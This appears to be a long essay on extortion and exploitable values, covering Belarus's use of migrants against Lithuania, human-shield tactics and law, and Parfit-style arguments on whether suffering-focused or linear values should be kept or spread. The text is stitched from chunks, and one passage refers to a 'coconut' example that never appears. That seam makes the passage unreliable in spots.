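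Lithuania's justice minister called the outcome a historic achievement. Kurier Wileński's *Litwa mówi o historycznym osiągnięciu. Jest wyrok EPTC ws. kryzysu* (2026) reports that her ministry thinks it will help Lithuania's case at the International Court of Justice, where Lithuania is claiming more than €200 million from Belarus. Making the threatener pay would discourage the tactic without turning anyone away, but Belarus may never pay.

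Critics think the migrants will be the ones harmed. The European Law Blog notes that Lithuania returned the Cubans six times in ten days, although they claimed to have asked for asylum each time, and later recognised them as refugees. It also finds the reasoning circular, because the Court's definition covers pressure that endangers a state's ability to meet its human rights obligations, which makes difficulty in complying a reason to require less compliance. Schmalz (2026), in *Nur ausnahmsweise statt absolut*, calls the foreseeable consequences disastrous.

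In terms of the earlier table, the judgments lower a government's loss from turning people away, which reduces what a threatener can extract from it. They don't reduce the loss to someone who cares about the migrants themselves.

Calling migrants weapons has a similar effect. Greenhill (2022), in *When Migrants Become Weapons*, says that what Lukashenko did was not original. She warns elsewhere of a "weaponization of the weaponization of migration", in which governments use the accusation, whether or not it is true, as cover for harsh policies that voters might otherwise resist. The label also obscures that migrants make their own decisions. Their reasons for fleeing can be genuine even if a dictator sold them the visa, and they may travel in larger numbers than the threatener planned or go somewhere else.

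### How human shields work

Armies and armed groups use human shields by placing or keeping civilians near a military target so that the enemy will not attack it. Suppose the target is worth 100 units to an attacker, each civilian beside it has a 50% chance of dying in an attack, and the attacker counts each death as a loss of 20. Each shield adds an expected loss of 10, so more than ten are enough to stop the attack. If the attacker counts each death as a loss of only 4, the defender needs more than 50. No number of shields will stop an attacker who gives civilian deaths no weight. An attacker who discounts only the harm that others do is still vulnerable, because he would be doing the killing himself, as would a train driver who drove into protesters chained to the line.

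In the Bosnian war, using human shields worked at first and then failed. In May 1995 NATO aircraft bombed an ammunition depot near Pale, the Bosnian Serb headquarters. Bosnian Serb forces then seized more than 200 UN peacekeepers and observers and chained some of them to possible targets. The air strikes stopped, and the captors released the hostages over the following weeks. By the end of August the UN had moved its exposed peacekeepers out of reach, and NATO began a much larger campaign. But the peacekeepers included soldiers from NATO countries, so the captors were relying on those countries' concern for their own troops rather than for strangers.

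In 2015, Human Rights Watch reported that the Syrian rebel group Jaysh al-Islam was holding civilians to deter government attacks (Greenhill, reposted on Gorilla Radio Blog as *Demographic Bombing*, 2016). Many of the captives were Alawites, members of then-President Bashar al-Assad's religious community. The rebels presumably chose them because the presence of ordinary residents in rebel areas had done little to deter his forces. The government kept bombing the area.

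An attacker who does care about civilians may also attack if the stakes are high enough. According to the UN human rights office, ISIS forced thousands of civilians to move with its fighters in and around Mosul in 2016 and 2017. Iraqi forces and the US-led coalition still took the city, and thousands of civilians died.

A defender can gain from shields even when they fail to stop an attack, because killing civilians exposes an attacker who claims to respect the laws of war to charges of hypocrisy. Israel accuses the Palestinian group Hamas of exploiting this by operating from homes and hospitals in Gaza. Hamas denies using civilians as shields. Palestinians and some Israeli soldiers have told journalists that Israeli units forced Palestinians to enter buildings and tunnels ahead of the troops. The Israeli army says it prohibits the practice, which Israel's Supreme Court restricted in 2005.

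### Whether shields change what an attacker may do

The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions bans using civilians as human shields for military targets, and the statute of the International Criminal Court makes this a war crime in international conflicts. Under the protocol, an attacker still has duties to civilians when the other side violates this ban. The attacker must take precautions, and must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.

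Lawyers disagree about how to count human shields when judging whether an attack is proportionate. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that civilians forced to act as shields keep their full protection. The Israeli scholar Yoram Dinstein argues that the test must be looser when the defender has deliberately put civilians in the way, since otherwise the defender benefits from a crime. The first edition of the US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*, in 2015, said that harm to human shields would not make an attack disproportionate. A 2016 revision required involuntary shields to be counted again.

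In 2006 Israel's Supreme Court said that people who volunteer to shield fighters are taking a direct part in hostilities, which would make them lawful targets, while those forced to do so are victims. The Red Cross agrees about volunteers who physically block soldiers, but not about those whose presence only makes an attack harder to justify legally. In practice, a pilot can rarely tell which people are there by choice.

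Giving shields less weight would make the tactic less useful, but it could also put more people in danger. If the attacker in the numerical example counts each shield at half weight, the defender needs 20 people instead of 10 to cancel out the value of the target. Giving shields no weight removes the incentive to use them, but civilians already placed there by the defender, whose policy they did not choose, would lose all protection from the rule.

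### Threats that leave no record

Cases like these can't show directly how much concern for others increases a target's vulnerability. A threatener usually won't threaten a government it expects to be indifferent, so there is no record of the threats that indifference prevents.

Suppose there are 100 concerned governments and 100 indifferent ones. Threateners target 40 of the concerned governments, and 30 concede. They also target four of the indifferent governments, and three concede for unrelated reasons, such as a fear of disorder. Overall, the concerned governments are ten times as likely to be threatened and ten times as likely to concede. But a historian who looked only at the governments that were threatened would find that 75% of threats succeeded in both groups, and might conclude that concern made no difference.

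Many cases may be missing even among threats that governments did make. Greenhill has said the second edition of her book will add dozens of cases, many of them historical ones she did not know about when she wrote the first.

Indifference to suffering also has disadvantages that a list of threats leaves out. Jaysh al-Islam could not stop the Syrian government's attacks by holding civilians, but it could still fire rockets at Damascus. The sanctions that Lukashenko resented were largely a response to how he treated his opponents. To find out whether governments concerned about suffering do worse overall, researchers would have to list governments instead of threats and count what each lost to sanctions, rebellion and war as well as to extortion.

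## Whether exploitability counts against holding or spreading a value

Suppose researchers made that count and found that governments concerned about suffering lose more overall. Such a government might conclude that it was wrong to care about suffering, that it should try to care less, or that it should stop encouraging others to care. Each conclusion needs its own argument. A value can be correct even if its holders would do more good by acting from other motives, and people can have reason to keep a value they would be unwise to spread.

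### Whether an exploitable value is more likely to be mistaken

A kidnapper has power over parents because they love their child, and nobody concludes from this that children do not matter. The kidnapper would have the same power whether or not the parents' love was justified, so the kidnapper's success is not evidence about whether it is. Philosophers call being open to extortion the wrong kind of reason for giving up a belief, because it is an effect of holding the belief and does not bear on whether the belief is true.

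In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines learning that he is fatally ill and paying a hypnotist to make him believe he is healthy. The hypnotist must also make him forget the arrangement, since he could not keep the belief if he remembered how he got it. To stop Alice from exploiting him, Bob could hire a hypnotist to convince him that animal suffering is unimportant, but he would have the same problem.

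Parfit also imagines that Satan knows which moral theory is best and makes believing it have effects that are bad by the theory's own standards. If the theory forbids deceiving and coercing people, those who believe it end up doing more of both. It might then be better if nobody believed the theory, but it would still be the best one. Alice does something similar on a smaller scale by making Bob's concern for animals dangerous to animals. Her power over him does not show that the animals' suffering does not matter, because whether it matters does not depend on whether she is there.

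Some objections that seem to be about extortion are really about how a value weighs outcomes. If a target gives preventing extreme suffering lexical priority, he will give up all his art and education to remove a one-in-a-billion chance that Alice, an extortionist, will cause it. We can test whether extortion is the problem by replacing Alice with a flood that has the same chance of causing the same harm. If the sacrifice still seems absurd, the problem lies in his priorities. If it seems right for preventing the flood but wrong for satisfying Alice, the objection is to rewarding her, and he can accept that objection without caring any less about the victims.

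### Values that defeat their own aims

Parfit thinks bad effects might refute a theory if they result from people doing what it requires. He calls a theory directly collectively self-defeating if people are certain to achieve its aims less well when everyone successfully follows it than when nobody does. Fullhart illustrates this in *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory* (2023) with a prisoner's dilemma between two arrested bank robbers. If both follow their self-interest, they betray each other and serve seven years each, instead of the one year each would have served if both had stayed silent.

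Extortion can create a similar problem for people who want to minimise suffering. Suppose again that ten people each face 20 demands for 5 units, and that each refusal leads to 50 units of suffering. They would otherwise spend the money on relieving suffering, and the threateners give up only if all ten refuse. If nine are paying, the tenth should pay too, because his refusal would cause harm without deterring anyone. When all ten reason like this, they pay every demand and leave 1,000 units of suffering unrelieved. If all ten had refused the first demand, the threateners would have caused 500 units of suffering and then stopped.

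Refusing together is also consistent with their theory, because if nine refuse, the tenth does the most good by refusing too. Fullhart calls a theory "possibly directly self-defeating" if people can successfully follow it but would have achieved its aims better by acting differently, including by following it another way. The robbers have only one way to follow self-interest, and it ends badly for both. In these examples, at least, the suffering-focused view does better than the self-regarding one.

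Fullhart argues that neither kind of self-defeat is in itself a reason to reject a theory, because a self-defeating theory can still be consistent, guide people's choices and provide a standard for criticising those choices. Most people who discuss the robbers' case already accept that the correct theory of self-interest is self-defeating. Anyone who rejected suffering-focused views for being self-defeating would therefore have to explain why the same objection doesn't rule out that theory of self-interest.

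### Morality as something people agree on

The case for treating exploitability as evidence against a value is stronger if people invent morality than if they discover it. Parfit discusses J. L. Mackie, who thought that people invent morality and objected to theories that most people would seldom follow even if they accepted them. Parfit also discusses John Rawls's "publicity condition", which requires a moral theory to be one that everyone ought to accept and publicly acknowledge to each other.

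If the purpose of morality is to let people with different aims live together, an exploitable principle may be badly designed. Suppose a society publicly agrees that everyone must pay a threatener whenever this reduces expected suffering. People who don't care about suffering will also know the rule, and the most ruthless will gain power over the most conscientious by making threats. Anyone who might become a target has reason to reject the rule, and on this view of morality, that reason counts against it as a moral principle.

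But this counts more against the rule about giving in to extortion than against concern for suffering. The same society could agree that suffering deserves special weight and that nobody should reward extortion. Such an agreement might also be made without some of those whose interests are at stake. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out in the Forethought essay that discrimination declined partly because its victims protested and organised, which chickens cannot do. An agreement to ignore animals because concern for them is exploitable might suit everyone who took part, while leaving the animals as badly off as before.

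People often give up values because of pressure rather than argument, which weakens another argument someone might make, that good values should be able to survive among people who disagree. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention the Mormon Church, which had endorsed polygamy until the US federal government put it under intense pressure to stop. In 1890 the Church's president reported a revelation that it should prohibit plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. They may be right to disapprove, but not because the government was powerful.

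Parfit does not try to settle whether people discover morality or create it. Someone who thinks people discover it can treat exploitability as only a practical problem. Someone who thinks people create it has a reason to reject some public rules, but would still need to show that no acceptable rule could combine deep concern for suffering with resistance to threats.

### Changing motives without changing beliefs

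A person who is sure his values are correct may still have reason to change what motivates him. Parfit calls a theory indirectly self-defeating if people who try to achieve its aims achieve them less well as a result. In one of his examples, a man's car breaks down in the desert, and he offers the only other driver a large reward to take him home. He can pay only once they arrive, he is a poor liar, and he never does anything he believes will be worse for him. The driver can tell that the man will not pay and leaves him there. The man would have been better off if he were someone who keeps promises even at a loss.

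Parfit denies that this refutes the theory that people should do what is best for themselves, because under that theory the man should become trustworthy if he can. The bad result comes from a disposition that the theory gives him reason to lose. Similarly, if a doctor advises a patient to move to a healthier climate and the patient refuses and dies, we cannot blame the doctor's advice.

Parfit makes the same defence of consequentialism, the view that people should make outcomes as good as possible. He thinks that if everyone were always trying to improve the world, they would lose much of the happiness that comes from loving particular people and caring about their work. A consequentialist should therefore want parents to love their own children especially, even though this love sometimes leads them to do less good. By the same reasoning, a suffering-focused person should stop being directly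 motivated to reduce suffering if stopping would lead to less of it.

Parfit's armed robbery example applies this to extortion. A robber breaks into a house and threatens to shoot the owner's children one by one unless the owner opens his safe within five minutes. The owner fears that the robber will kill them all even if he gets the gold. He takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational, then says that he loves his children and so begs the robber to kill them. Threats and torture no longer work on him, so the robber can only flee. The owner's love for his children is his reason for taking the drug.

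Parfit extends his point about the coconut from rationality to morality, arguing that acting on a disposition may be wrong even if someone ought to give himself that disposition. Bob might have a duty to make himself indifferent to animals if that were the only way he could protect them, but this would not show that animals do not matter or that neglecting them later would be right.

*On Indirectly Self-defeating Moral Theories* (Journal of Moral Philosophy, 2008) challenges Parfit's view that indirect self-defeat is harmless. It argues that consequentialists cannot simply borrow the decision procedures of people who reject consequentialism. This could matter for extortion, because a target who refuses to pay only because refusing usually reduces suffering loses that reason when refusing would increase it, and a threatener will look for those cases. Someone who thinks that paying extortionists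 is wrong in itself would still have a reason to refuse.

### What happens to everyone else he helps

The father takes the drug for a few minutes and neglects nobody important in that time. Bob's indifference would last longer, and most animal suffering has nothing to do with Alice. Suppose Bob can relieve 100 units of suffering a year, and threateners demand a total of 20 units of his money a year. The table compares Bob's options by his current values.

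| What Bob does | Suffering he relieves | Suffering threateners cause | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps his concern and pays | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Keeps his concern and refuses, and the threats stop | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Keeps his concern and refuses, and the threats continue | 100 | 150 | −50 |
| Becomes indifferent, and the threats stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even if refusal fails, Bob does better to pay than to stop caring about suffering. Indifference is his best option only if threateners would take everything he has if he paid and, if he refused, would cause more suffering than he relieves. Otherwise, he should keep his values and look for a better policy.

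Indifference might not stop the threats. Alice would have to believe that Bob had changed, and if making a threat takes little effort, she might try anyway. Bob probably couldn't change quickly, either. Parfit describes a mother, Clare, who would save her own child instead of several strangers. She could not lose her love for the child in time to save the strangers, and human love does not stop whenever other people's lives are at stake. Bob's concern would probably not disappear when Alice appeared and return when she left, either.

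He could try to stop caring about harm that someone causes in order to extort him, while still caring about other harm. But he would then have no reason to rescue Alice's victims, even if he could do so without giving anything up. If he instead adopts a policy of not paying, he can still rescue them or call the police. He also doesn't have to decide how much to care about people who suffer for several reasons, such as victims of a famine that a drought started and a ruler prolonged.

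Bob could instead put his money in a trust that relieves suffering and cannot pay threateners, and then change his motives. The trust would keep helping animals, but once Bob is indifferent, he might work against it by investing his remaining money in factory farms. Fullhart discusses a similar conflict for a 20-year-old left-winger who knows that he will be right-wing by 60. If he commits $50,000 to left-wing causes now and gives $50,000 to right-wing causes later, the gifts cancel out. At both ages, he would rather have given nothing to either side.

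If a whole movement changed its values to escape extortion, it might be unable to change back. Parfit considers a society that replaces its moral theory with a more useful one and has to forget why it did so. If circumstances changed and the new theory became disastrous, nobody would know they had reason to revise it. He suggests a few people should keep the old theory and evidence of what happened. A suffering-focused movement that changed its values would need such people in case threats became rare or the law began to prevent them.

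### Whether to spread the value

According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, spreading a value makes threateners more likely to target that value instead of someone else's, but it also increases the number of people who might punish them. The essay calls the second effect a weak argument for moral advocacy and says it is unclear which effect is larger.

Whether exploitability counts against holding or spreading a value can change as a movement grows. For example, suppose a society has 100 people, and everyone who holds a certain value would pay a threatener 2 units to spare the same victims. Preparing the threat costs her 10 units. Holders, including those who have paid, may also boycott anyone who makes such threats, and each boycotter makes her lose 3 units. Once there are 50 holders, they can pass a law that adds an expected penalty of 200 units.

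| Holders | Total payments | Threatener's net gain if 20% join the boycott | Threatener's net gain if 80% join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | −3 | −12 |
| 20 | 40 | 18 | −18 |
| 45 | 90 | 53 | −28 |
| 50 | 100 | −140 | −230 |

If more than two-thirds of holders join the boycott, each new holder makes the threat less profitable. If fewer join, each new holder makes it more profitable until the movement is large enough to pass the law, so a loosely organised movement that grows from 5 people to 45 and then stops becomes a better target. The holders' power also matters, since converting one minister might do more to bring about the law than converting 30 ordinary citizens.

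The law's supporters also don't all have to share the value. If 30 other people oppose extortion in general, 20 holders of the value are enough to pass the law. Those 30 help punish threateners without adding to what threateners can collect. A vulnerable movement might therefore do better to spread opposition to extortion before spreading its own values.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* predicts that most agents would benefit from measures against extortion, as long as they don't know whether they will be threateners or targets. But everyone would prefer that others do the work. The most vulnerable agents gain the most from these measures, so they have the most reason to contribute. If suffering-focused people are especially vulnerable, they should expect to do more than their share.

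People with suffering-focused values have a particular reason to worry about becoming more frequent targets, even if the total number of threats stays the same. Suppose threateners make 100 threats a year and carry out five. If they usually target art lovers, they burn five paintings. If suffering-focused values become more common and threateners target those instead, they torture five groups of animals. Someone who wants to minimise suffering would much prefer that they burn the paintings.

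### What advocacy achieves apart from extortion

These dangers must be weighed against the suffering that advocacy prevents. Baumann argues in *Arguments for and against moral advocacy* that a small concerned minority may achieve much of the possible benefit. People generally care little about farm animals, yet societies have introduced basic welfare laws and require stunning before slaughter. Baumann thinks these measures prevent a large fraction of the suffering that would otherwise occur, although factory farming is still horrific. The people and firms that cause most of this suffering do so for profit or convenience, not to influence anyone who cares about animals.

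If 20 new advocates secure a law that prevents 100 units of suffering a year, they can attract some threats and still do good. A 10% annual chance that someone carries out a threat to cause 50 units of suffering would reduce the expected benefit by only 5 units. But a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of a million units would add 1,000 expected units of suffering, ten times what the law prevents. The case for advocacy therefore depends heavily on whether such large threats are credible, and nobody appears to have estimated this.

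Baumann's case also assumes that better values lead to better actions on average. One possible exception he mentions is that many animal rights advocates support preserving wilderness, where wild animals suffer. Giving in to extortion is another way good values could lead to bad results.

Baumann replies to the objection that advocacy is a zero-sum contest, in which each group's efforts provoke others to promote opposing values. He thinks this is unlikely for compassionate values, because many people disagree with them but few would fight for their opposite. His reply is less reassuring about extortion, because threateners can exploit a value without opposing it. They may even welcome its spread, since more people will then give in to their threats.

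The risk of extortion also depends on which values advocates spread. Baumann's list of candidates includes concern for all sentient beings and consequentialism. Convincing people that insects matter gives threateners more beings they can threaten to harm. Accepting consequentialism may weaken people's belief that the threatener alone is responsible for carrying out a threat, and that belief would help them refuse. Advocates could reduce both risks by also teaching people how to respond to threats.

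Secrecy might protect against extortion, because a threatener cannot exploit values she does not know about. Parfit discusses Henry Sidgwick's suggestion that it might be best if only an enlightened few believed some moral doctrines and kept them hidden. Bernard Williams called this "Government House" morality, because it treats the majority like the inhabitants of a colony. Secrecy would also stop people who fear extortion from recruiting allies, organising a boycott or campaigning for a law, because nobody would know what they want to protect.

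### Whether exploited values die out

Even if exploitability is no evidence against a value, it might reduce the value's influence. People who keep paying threateners have less to spend on politics, education and persuasion, while the threateners have more. Over time, people who cannot be extorted would gain more influence over the future.

Small losses could add up. If a group loses 2% of its resources to extortion every year and otherwise grows as fast as everyone else, after a century it has about 13% of what it would have had. But growing just over 2% a year faster would cancel the loss, and the group might manage this if its concern for others made it a more trusted trading partner or attracted more recruits. Extortion would drive a value out only if the losses exceeded the combined gains from such advantages.

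Any simple version of the argument fails because a trait can be easy to exploit and still spread if its other effects are useful enough. Love for one's children, for example, makes parents extremely vulnerable to kidnappers, yet it remains almost universal because children need their parents' care to survive.

When people with exploited values do lose resources, how bad the loss is by their own standards depends on how they value additional resources. If resources fall from 100 units to 13, someone with linear values loses 87% of the value he had, while someone with the satiable values w/(1 + w), where w is his resources, loses only about 6%. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that, on some easily satisfied views, a small fraction of all resources could be enough to achieve a near-best future. A gradual loss of resources is therefore worse on linear views, even if those views do not make their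 holders concede more to any particular threat.

A value's decline would not show that the value was mistaken. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that modern values might be much more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War. The cause would have been military power, not the merits of authoritarianism. If anything, people who expect concern for suffering to decline have more reason to act on it now, since fewer people will do so later.

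#### Competition to settle space

Competition to settle space leads to a similar prediction, even without extortion. Two groups might both want to fill other star systems with happy lives. If only one of them also cares about preventing suffering, it will spend time and resources making sure that its expansion doesn't cause any. Without these precautions, the other group will expand faster and end up controlling more of the universe.

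The cautious group could try to settle first and deal with suffering later, but some precautions cannot wait. Before meeting other settlers, it would have to think about how to avoid conflict with them. Its settlement methods might also cause suffering, for example in simulated minds it used along the way.

A better policy towards threats would not help here, because the cautious group falls behind as a result of its own precautions. This argument also does not count against resource-linear values. Someone who wants as many galaxies as possible has a strong motive to expand quickly, so competition in space would tend to favour linear values even if extortion worked against them. Both arguments imply that concern for suffering will decline, but neither includes an estimate of how large the decline would be.

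### Uncertainty about values and a floor adopted for safety

Many people are unsure whether there is a limit to how bad things can get. The linear target with 100 units would give up everything to protect ten victims if harm has no floor, but never more than 10 units if the floor is the loss from one victim. If he thinks the two views are equally likely and averages the losses they imply, the threatener can take everything by threatening 19 victims. Even if he is 90% confident in the floor, threatening 91 is enough.

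He could instead divide his resources between the two views and let each control half. The half governed by the view without a floor could lose all 50 of its units, and the other half would give up at most 10, so he would lose at most 60. Unlike averaging, this limits his losses. But it also limits what he would spend to prevent an equally terrible natural disaster.

Moorhouse and MacAskill instead recommend responding to uncertainty by trying hard to prevent executed threats, even if this requires sacrifices, because most of the moral views they consider are sensitive to such threats. People who disagree about how much suffering matters could support this together.

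A floor would protect a target, but if morality is something people discover, that protection is no evidence that harm has a limit. He could still act as if it did, but this would affect more than his response to threats. Suppose an earthquake traps five people, he counts each death as a loss of 10 units, and rescuing them all would take 40. Without a floor, he would rescue them to prevent a loss of 50. With a floor at the loss from one death, he would spend no more than 10 units, so he would leave all five to die.

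A limit on concessions would protect him with less harm to others than a floor would. He could refuse ever to give a threatener more than 10 units, while still spending 40 on the earthquake. But a ruler could get around this limit by secretly causing a famine to attract aid. A floor works even when he cannot tell extortion from misfortune, though leaving earthquake victims to die is a serious drawback.

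Someone who believes in a floor on moral grounds does not have this problem, since he thinks that further harm makes things little or no worse. He needs an argument for that belief that would be equally convincing in a world without threateners. Even then, the floor only limits the damage. According to Moorhouse and MacAskill, if goods and bads count separately and the floor is at least as deep as the ceiling is high, a future with a small but meaningful share of executed threats would probably reach both, making its overall value zero at best.

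### Replies from each side

Defenders of suffering-focused views can point out that their main arguments have nothing to do with strategy. In *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding argues that it is unclear in what sense happiness can outweigh suffering, or what would justify claiming that it does. He discusses Ursula Le Guin's story of Omelas, a city whose people can flourish only if one child lives in constant misery. Some citizens decide that their happiness cannot justify this and leave. Someone who agrees with those citizens has no reason to reconsider on learning that a threatener could exploit concern for the child.

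Vinding also gives an example of a belief that might be useful but false. He cites the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who asked students at random moments whether they would relive the experience they just had. On average, they said no 72% of the time. Metzinger admits that this small pilot study proves little, but he uses it to suggest that people evolved to think their lives are better than they are because this keeps them going. If optimism can be useful without that being evidence that life is good, then the inconvenience of a suffering-focused view doesn't count as evidence against it either.

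These replies defend the value but do not settle how its holders should act. A suffering-focused person who ignored extortion would fail by their own standards, because threats that are carried out and unwise concessions can both increase suffering.

Defenders of linear moral views can say that saving the thousandth person matters as much to that person as saving the first did to the first. Adopting a ceiling to become less exploitable would mean treating later lives as less important because of what a threatener might do. They can also deny that a ceiling would protect them, since a satiable target who cares about others may give up even more than a linear one.

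The man who wants endless shrines to himself cannot appeal to anyone else's interests, so he has less reason to keep his values. If extortion makes his ambition frustrating, he can learn to be content with one shrine, and his wanting less won't make anyone suffer. The change would probably be good for him if happiness is what makes a life go well. But if a life goes well when the person's current desires are fulfilled, giving them up might be a loss that no amount of safety could make up for.
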